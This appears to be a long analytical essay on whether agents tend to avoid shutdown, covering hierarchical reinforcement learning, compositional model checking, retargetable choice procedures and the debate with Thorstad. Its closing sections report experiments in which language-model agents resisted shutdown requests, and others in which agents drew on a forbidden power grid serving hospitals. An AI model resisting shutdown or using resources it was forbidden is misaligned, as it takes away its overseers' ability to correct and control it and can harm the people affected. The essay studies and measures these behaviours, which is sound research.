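In both of Shimi's examples, continuing at one decision is an option that takes one step and always leads to the next state. Continuing twice therefore has the same transition model in both, with an entry of γ² for the state where the agent can choose C or D. But for an average-optimal agent, continuing twice is optimal for 1/2 of goals when the exits are separate and for 2/3 when both lead to death. The fractions differ because whether an option is optimal depends on the agent's alternatives, which the option's transition model doesn't include.

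### Blocks with one exit

In this section, a block is a group of states, and its exits are the states where the agent can leave it. Exits therefore include states that lead to further decisions.

Suppose a block of decisions has one exit, the agent is certain to leave eventually, and there is no discounting. The value of each policy inside the block is then its expected reward there plus the value of the exit. The exit's value is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest expected reward inside the block is best whatever comes later. We can therefore solve the block alone and replace it with a single action.

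With discounting, the agent may need to know what comes after a block to choose the best route through it, even if the block has only one exit. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent can cross the block in one step with no reward or in two steps with a reward of 1 on the first. If the exit is worth V, the quick route is worth 0.9V and the slow route is worth 1 + 0.81V, so the slow route is better only if V is below about 11.1. The same problem arises without discounting if the agent might never get out. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 but reaches the exit only 90% of the time, and another gives no reward but always reaches it. The first is better only if V is below 10.

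Under average reward, rewards inside the block don't affect the average. If the block has only one exit and the agent is certain to leave by it, every way through the block is optimal for every goal. The block then contributes a factor of 1 to the joint fraction, and we can drop it from the sequence.

### Two doors

If a block has two exits, solving it alone can give the wrong answer even without discounting. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) illustrates this with a robot that starts in a left-hand room and must reach a goal in the room on the right. Two doors connect the rooms, and each move gives a reward of −1. The goal is two moves away from just beyond the upper door and six moves away from just beyond the lower door.

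A programmer splits the job into two subtasks, leaving the left room and then going to the goal. If the first subtask treats both doors as equally good, the robot learns to leave by the nearer one. Suppose the far side of the upper door is four moves from the start and two from the goal, and the far side of the lower door is two moves from the start and six from the goal. The robot goes through the lower door and needs 2 + 6 = 8 moves, when the upper door would have taken 4 + 2 = 6.

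Dietterich uses this example to distinguish two kinds of optimality. A policy is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is optimal for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it calls. It is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of all policies that fit the hierarchy. Leaving by the nearer door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. He says earlier researchers had not noticed the problem because each of their subtasks had a single final state.

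The mistake in the example can be repaired by assigning values of −2 to the upper door and −6 to the lower door in the first subtask. The robot then leaves by the upper door, and the two standards agree. But either the programmer has to know these values in advance or the robot has to learn them. Dietterich describes a method by Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin that starts with guesses, solves the subtasks, and updates the guesses from the result. The method reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the whole problem repeatedly and is not always faster than solving it without a hierarchy.

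A poor choice of subtasks can not only lengthen the robot's route but also keep it from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right-hand room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most cells a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever.

Dietterich still chose recursive optimality for his learning algorithm because it lets a robot learn a subtask once and reuse it in many places. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a compromise in which the designer gives selected subtasks the relevant facts, such as the final destination, so that they can choose the exit that makes the whole journey shortest.

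A robot that treats all exits as equally good leaves by the nearest one, regardless of what is valuable beyond the room under its goal. We therefore can't predict which exit it will take from the fraction of goals for which each exit is optimal.

### Counting goals at the exits

Suppose an average-optimal agent is in a deterministic block with two exits, x and y. Exit x leads to three outcomes and y leads to one. If the four outcomes are separate and have different values, x is optimal for 3/4 of goals. If y's outcome is also reachable from x, then x is always at least as good as y.

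Looking at each exit separately can't distinguish these cases. Let the values of the outcomes be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and compare a block where y leads to a fourth outcome with one where y leads to one of x's three:

| | y leads to a fourth outcome | y leads to one of x's three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of x | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Average value of y | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of goals for which x is optimal | 3/4 | 1 |
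| Share of goals for which only x is optimal | 3/4 | 2/3 |

The whole distribution of values for x is the same in both blocks, and so is the one for y. The blocks differ in how the two values vary together. To combine blocks, we therefore need the joint distribution of the exit values across goals.

As with single exits, the number of decisions inside the block matters only if it changes how many different outcomes they lead to. Grouping decisions into blocks removes the complication of shared outcomes if the exits that share an outcome are in the same block, but not if they are in different blocks.

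Rewards inside the block can reverse the comparison. Suppose every goal subtracts 0.2 for taking the longer way to x. With four separate outcomes, x is now optimal for 55% of goals. If y leads to one of x's three outcomes, x is optimal for only 47%, although it was optimal for every goal without the penalty. When the shared outcome has the highest reward, y is now strictly better because it leads to the same outcome with a smaller penalty.

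### A value for every exit

To find the best way through a block, all the agent needs to know about what lies beyond it is the value of each exit. *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) calls a list of these values an exit profile. Each profile defines a separate problem within the block, and the solution to that problem is called an option. The paper's planning method computes one option for each of several profiles, then solves a smaller problem whose states are the start and all the exits.

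This saves work when blocks repeat. In their example, a robot collects rubbish in a building where many floors have the same layout. It needs to solve each type of floor only once per profile and can then reuse the results on every floor of that type.

Nobody knows the true exit values before solving the whole problem, so the planner has to try a range of profiles. Wen and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, the total loss is at most Δ × |E|, where |E| is the number of exit states and Δ is the most the agent can lose in one block if it is limited to the computed options. With 20 exit states and a loss of at most 0.05 per block, the plan loses at most 1 in total compared with the best possible plan.

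The planner may need many options to cover the possible profiles. If exit values range from 0 to 10 and every possible profile must be within 0.1 of one the planner tries, a simple grid has 100 profiles for one exit, 10,000 for two and a million for three. Δ is then at most 0.2.

One option per exit is enough if the agent can always tell in advance which exit a given policy will lead to, as in a deterministic block. As with a single exit, the best route to a given exit is the one with the highest reward on the way. The exit's value doesn't change which route that is, because the setting has no discounting. A deterministic block therefore works exactly like one decision with as many actions as exits.

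If an average-optimal agent in a deterministic environment must leave a block of decisions, we can therefore treat the block as one decision and multiply fractions for blocks as we did for single decisions. A block's fraction is the share of goals whose best outcome lies beyond the chosen exit, among those whose best outcome lies beyond the block.

### Trade-offs between exits

If chance affects which exit the agent reaches, choosing an exit is no longer enough, because the agent may have to accept a lower chance of reaching one exit to get a higher chance of reaching another. Researchers in model checking, which uses a mathematical model of a system to calculate what the system can or must do, have developed exact methods for this case.

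In *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023) describe a large MDP as a string diagram, with wires connecting the exits of some blocks to the entrances of others. For a fixed policy, they prove rules like those for options but without discounting. The matrices of exit probabilities multiply, and expected rewards add after weighting by those probabilities. To find the best policy, their program records the results of many policies for each block and discards one only if another does at least as well at every exit. They note that an earlier method assumed the best policy for each block is part of a best policy for the whole, which in practice limits each block to one exit.

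The experiments also bear on how finely to divide a sequence. One model consisted of 50 batches of 100 packets sent over an unreliable network. Solving it as a whole took about a minute, and splitting it into individual positions did not finish within the 20 minutes allowed. Treating each batch as a block took between one and three seconds.

*Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example that shows why a block of decisions may have no single best policy. One policy reaches the first exit with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.7. Another reaches them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. If the later decisions make the exits worth 0.8 and 0.3, the second policy is better, with a value of 0.54 compared with 0.37 for the first. If the exits are worth 0.2 and 0.7, the first policy is better, with a value of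 0.53 compared with 0.26.

We can turn this into a share of goals. Suppose the exit values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and failing to reach either exit is worth 0. The first policy is then better for 60% of goals. Now suppose the block allows two more policies:

| Policy | Chance of first exit | Chance of second exit | Share of goals for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.7 | 40% |
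| Second | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.5 | 35% |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0% |

No other policy in the table reaches both exits at least as often as the fourth. But choosing the first policy with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.4 reaches the first exit just as often as the fourth does, and the second exit slightly more often. The fourth policy is therefore not best for any positive exit values.

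A block's trade-off curve, or Pareto curve, consists of the combinations of exit probabilities for which no policy can improve the probability at one exit without a loss at another. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) proves that these curves are enough to combine blocks exactly. Replacing each block with a small MDP that has one action for each corner of its curve leaves the combined system's trade-offs unchanged.

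Exact curves can have too many corners to compute, so the program calculates upper and lower bounds. When blocks follow one another without loops, the errors grow moderately. For example, errors of 0.1 and 0.05 in two blocks become an error of 0.165 in the combination. With loops, the errors can grow much more. In one example, the agent has a 99% chance of repeating the loop after each round. Bounds of 0.001 and 0.009 on its chance of leaving by the desired exit in a single round become bounds of 0.1 and 0.9 for the whole process. An error can also disappear if the best policy never enters the block that contains it.

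A full curve covers exit values that may never arise. The method with Pareto caching therefore uses the rest of the diagram to estimate what a block's exits are worth, then solves the block for those values. It stores the results and uses them to compute bounds for other exit values. It solves the block again only if the bounds are too far apart.

If goals give value only to final outcomes, a block's curve is the same for every goal, so we can compute it once and use it to count goals across a whole orbit. Each goal determines the block's exit values, which determine the best point on the curve. But we can't multiply the resulting shares of goals for several blocks without further argument, because the exit values for all the blocks come from the same goal.

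### When exact probabilities don't matter

Some goals require less information about each block. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that must visit certain marked states infinitely often with probability 1, such as a robot that has to keep returning to its charger. For this goal, it matters only whether each transition is possible, so changing a transition's probability from 0.75 to 0.7515746 makes no difference.

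For each entrance to a block, they consider every policy that avoids certain failure inside the block. They record the set of exits the agent might leave by under each policy, and whether the policy can reach a marked state. A list of reachable exits would not be enough. Suppose one policy always leaves by x, while another leaves by x or y at random. If y leads to a dead end, only the first policy can succeed, but a block without that policy would have the same list of reachable exits.

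van der Vegt and colleagues prove that this summary is both sufficient and necessary. With n exits there are up to 2^(n+1) − 1 combinations of an exit set and a yes or no for marked states, which is 7 for two exits and 2,047 for ten. Their faster algorithm avoids listing them all. It begins with a policy that reaches as many entrances as possible, removes the entrances from which the agent can't avoid failure, and repeats this until nothing changes. The time it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

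## Do the results hold for agents that are not optimal?

The fractions so far describe agents that always choose optimally. Real agents make mistakes, settle for less than the best or choose partly at random. The tendency still largely holds for such agents at a single decision. Over a sequence of decisions, whether it holds depends on whether the agent picks a destination or each step.

### Choice procedures that can be redirected

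Turner and Tadepalli show that the argument for one decision also holds for agents that are not optimal, provided that their choice procedure takes a goal as input and responds when the goal's values are permuted. They call a procedure retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every goal that makes the agent more likely to choose from A than from B into one that makes it more likely to choose from B. The counting argument for optimal agents then works the same way, whether it uses one permutation or n.

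Many procedures qualify. In Shimi's shared-death example, suppose death, C and D are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent picks one of these outcomes and then goes there:

| How the agent picks an outcome | Chance of death if death is worth 10 | If worth 5 | If worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best one | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax: probability proportional to e^value | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
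| Best of two random draws, repeats allowed | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 |
| Satisficing: at random among those worth at least 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| At random among all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The worst one | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All these procedures depend only on the values of the outcomes, not on their names. The chance of death when death is worth 10 is therefore the chance that the agent picks whichever outcome is worth 10, and the same holds for the other two values. Since the agent always picks one outcome, each row adds up to 1, however well or badly the agent chooses, and the average chance of death over the orbit is 1/3.

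An agent that always picks its worst outcome therefore survives as often, averaged over goals, as one that always picks its best. With N other outcomes and any number of exits to the same death state, the average chance of survival is N/(N + 1). If each of k exits leads to its own outcome, the average chance of continuing throughout is N/(N + k). These are the same as the joint fractions for optimal agents when there are no ties.

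Some procedures are not retargetable, such as one that always goes left whatever its goal. Turner and Tadepalli also mention DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm that explores too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rewarding it for reaching distant rooms can't redirect it there, because it never finds them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will be more retargetable, since a useful algorithm can train agents for many tasks.

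### Random destinations and random steps

In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. The shared-death example shows how much this matters for a sequence. An agent that ignores its goal can choose at random in three ways:

| What the agent picks at random | Chance of death with two exits | Chance of survival with ten exits |
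|---|---|---|
| An outcome | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A complete path | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| An action at each decision | 3/4 | 1/1,024 |

With two exits there are three outcomes but four paths, two of which end in death. An agent that tosses a coin at each decision dies at the first with probability 1/2 and at the second with probability 1/4. The survival figures for ten exits match the joint fractions for the three descriptions of the final state, because picking a path treats death at each date as a separate option, just as recording the date of death in the final state does.

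The same difference appears when the agent does pay attention to its goal. Suppose softmax gives C a weight of 4, and D and death a weight of 1 each. If the agent applies softmax to the three outcomes, it survives with probability 5/6, or 83%, however many exits lead to death. If it applies softmax to complete paths and there are ten exits, it survives with probability 5/15, or 33%. If it instead compares death with the best outcome still reachable at each decision, it continues past each exit with probability 4/5, and survives all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%.

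This last agent shows that the tendency at single decisions need not carry over to the sequence. The orbit has three goals, which give the weight of 4 to C, D or death. If C or D has it, the agent is more likely to continue than to exit at every decision. If death has it, the two actions are equally likely at the first nine decisions, and exiting is more likely at the last. So at each decision, continuing is at least as likely as exiting for two or more of the three goals. Yet the agent probably dies within the ten decisions, whichever goal it has. Moving the high value from death to C raises its chance of survival only from 0.04% to 11%. The procedure is therefore retargetable at the last decision but not over the whole sequence.

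Turner and Tadepalli make a related point with *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose the agent will die unless its first move is down a ladder. Four of the five first moves are fatal, so a procedure that is retargetable across first moves will tend to choose a fatal one. But going down is optimal for most reward functions, because it keeps far more outcomes reachable. To predict survival, one has to show that the agent is retargetable across final outcomes.

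### Mistakes that add up

Suppose an agent intends to continue at every decision but takes the exit by mistake with probability 0.001, independently each time. The chance that it is still running after 1,000 decisions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368. This is true even if all the exits lead to the same death state, because the shared outcome links the agent's preferences at different decisions but not its mistakes.

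With 100 other outcomes, continuing throughout is optimal for 99% of goals, but only about 36% of agents with this error rate would do it. For agents to have a 90% chance of avoiding every mistake, the error rate would have to be about 0.0001.

Multiplying is correct only because the mistakes are independent, and an average error rate doesn't show whether they are. If one agent in a thousand misreads the situation the same way every time and the rest never do, the error rate at each decision is still 0.001, but 99.9% of agents make all 1,000 decisions without a mistake.

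Mistakes by an agent that means to accept shutdown have a different effect, because shutdown is final, while an agent that keeps running can be asked again. If the agent fails to shut down one time in ten, independently, the chance that it is still running after ten requests is one in ten billion. Repeating a request therefore makes eventual shutdown more likely, whatever the agent intends, provided its mistakes don't have the same cause every time.

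### Goals that are compatible with training

Besides assuming optimality, the theorems give equal weight to all permutations of a goal, although training favours some goals over others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals that are compatible with training, meaning those for which the agent's behaviour in the states it visited was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

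Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it has never visited, where one action shuts it down and no training state is reachable. Rewards in unvisited states had no effect on training, so swapping them turns one compatible goal into another. If shutdown is optimal under some compatible goal, the proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. Shutdown is then no longer optimal if the discount rate is high enough. With n such states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in every orbit.

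The stated assumptions are that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal uniformly at random from those compatible with training. The environment is also assumed to be finite, with non-negative rewards and a high discount rate, and the new situation is cut off from the states seen in training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as replacing one idealisation, optimality, with another, compatibility with training.

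Their model also makes shutdown less attractive than Turner's does, because the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 10, and the agent could stay in a state that gives 1 per step. In their model, an agent with a discount rate above 0.9 avoids shutdown. If shutdown gave 10 at every step, as Turner's final states do, the agent would choose shutdown at any discount rate.

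The cut-off from training is what keeps past choices from affecting the new decision. If shutdown already appeared in training, they matter through the same selection effect that can break the product for lotteries. Suppose an agent cares only about final outcomes, with exchangeable values and no ties. In training it chose between shutdown and nine other outcomes. Now it must choose between the same shutdown and ten new outcomes:

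| What the agent did in training | Share of compatible goals that avoid shutdown now |
|---|---|
| Never faced a choice about shutdown | 10/11 = 91% |
| Chose shutdown | 10/20 = 50% |
| Chose one of the nine other outcomes | 21/22 = 95% |

In the middle row, shutdown is the best of the ten training outcomes. The best of all twenty outcomes is equally likely to be one of these or one of the ten new ones, so the share is one half. If the agent had chosen shutdown over 99 alternatives instead of nine, the share would fall to 10/110, or 9%. Experience of shutdown in training can therefore matter a great deal even within this framework.

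Thorstad objects to the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one, and giving them more ways to behave badly hardly changes this. He argues that present AI systems also learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them in new situations. An agent could learn to honour shutdown requests in the same way. Thorstad seems right about the equal-likelihood assumption, which treats everything the agent has not visited as unrelated to everything it has. His objection does not settle whether training teaches agents the right lesson about shutdown, and he accepts that more experience of shutdown requests in training might help.

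### From counts of goals to a given agent

In May 2023, Turner added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* explaining why he considered the optimal-policy results practically irrelevant to alignment. He wrote that reward functions are not goals, that real policies are not optimal, and that the usual role of reward is to provide the gradients that update a policy network. He also wrote that his later work on retargetability treats reward more realistically.

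Given that work, researchers need to check whether a different reward function would have trained an agent that behaves differently in the relevant way, rather than whether an agent maximises its reward function. They can test this by training agents on permuted rewards. But the results describe the training process and still don't show which goal a particular agent has.

Thorstad objects that permuted goals are motivationally inert. His example is a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmail and murder are also possible, most permutations of the person's values favour a crime. That does not make this person likely to commit one, or show that they were lucky to avoid such values, because the values they acquired growing up were not random. Similarly, an agent that can learn values from reasonable training data may be far more likely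 to acquire some permutations than others.

The best reply is to treat the count as a starting point that training can shift. Suppose n outcomes require the agent to keep running, and training makes each goal that ranks shutdown first w times as likely as each other goal. Then the share of agents that keep running is n/(n + w). With 1,000 such outcomes, training must favour shutdown goals by a factor of 1,000 to make the odds even, and a factor of a million would reduce the share to about 0.1%. If a sequence has k shutdowns with separate outcomes, and training favours the goals for each by the same factor w, the share is N/(N + kw), where N is the number of outcomes that require the agent to avoid every shutdown.

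On this reply, the count can be used to work out how strongly training must favour shutdown, but not how strongly it actually does. Thorstad could accept the formula and answer that ordinary learning easily produces factors of this size, as human upbringing seems to do when it teaches people not to rob. The choice between these views depends on how trained systems behave.

### Measurements on trained systems

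Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When a prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. The instructions did not change which outcomes the models could reach, so counting outcomes can't explain why the rates fell.

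Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software agents at work. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten positions, for 63,000 planned tests. The agents could check a signature to confirm that a request was genuine. The researchers counted a reply as resistance if the agent postponed or refused shutdown, or carried on with the task.

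Overall resistance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. It was highest, at 3.6%, on Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks:

| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Request in first tenth | Request in last tenth | All positions | All positions, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 21.6% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
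| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.0% | 8.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

These rates leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, which made up another 14.4% of Qwen's. The rates also change over the course of a task. Qwen resisted less at later positions, largely because it called fewer requests suspicious. On SWE-bench Verified, overall resistance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the task to 1.2% in the last, and agents claimed more often that they had nearly finished. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the cases of resistance came after a successful signature check, so confirming a request did not guarantee compliance.

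Each test contained one request, so the rates for the ten positions do not show how often an agent would resist all ten requests in the same run. Suppose a Terminal-Bench run contained one request in each tenth of the run, and Qwen's measured rates still applied to each. By the earlier bounds, Qwen would resist all ten at most 2.9% of the time, which is its rate in the last tenth. If its responses were independent, it would resist all ten in about one in eight billion runs. In a real run, the agent would also remember the earlier requests and its replies, which could raise or lower its later rates.

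The tests also cover only how an agent responds after it receives a shutdown request. As Biyani and colleagues note, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for shutdown would count as fully compliant.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) did give agents repeated opportunities within a single run, though to take resources rather than to avoid shutdown. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, each losing one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a power grid that supplied 10 units at a time. The prompt forbade using the grid because it served hospitals and homes.

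Across 570 runs with 11 models, mostly from 2024, some models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never tapped the grid. Others tapped it up to 36 times in a run, an average of nine times per agent, even when they began with enough power to survive. Scarcity substantially increased this behaviour in nearly half of the models.

When models differ this much, their pooled rate is a poor predictor of behavior over a sequence of turns. Suppose half of all agents never tap the grid and the other half tap it on nine of 13 turns. The average rate is then about 35% per turn. If the turns were treated as independent, the predicted share of agents that never tap the grid would be only 0.4%, instead of 50%.
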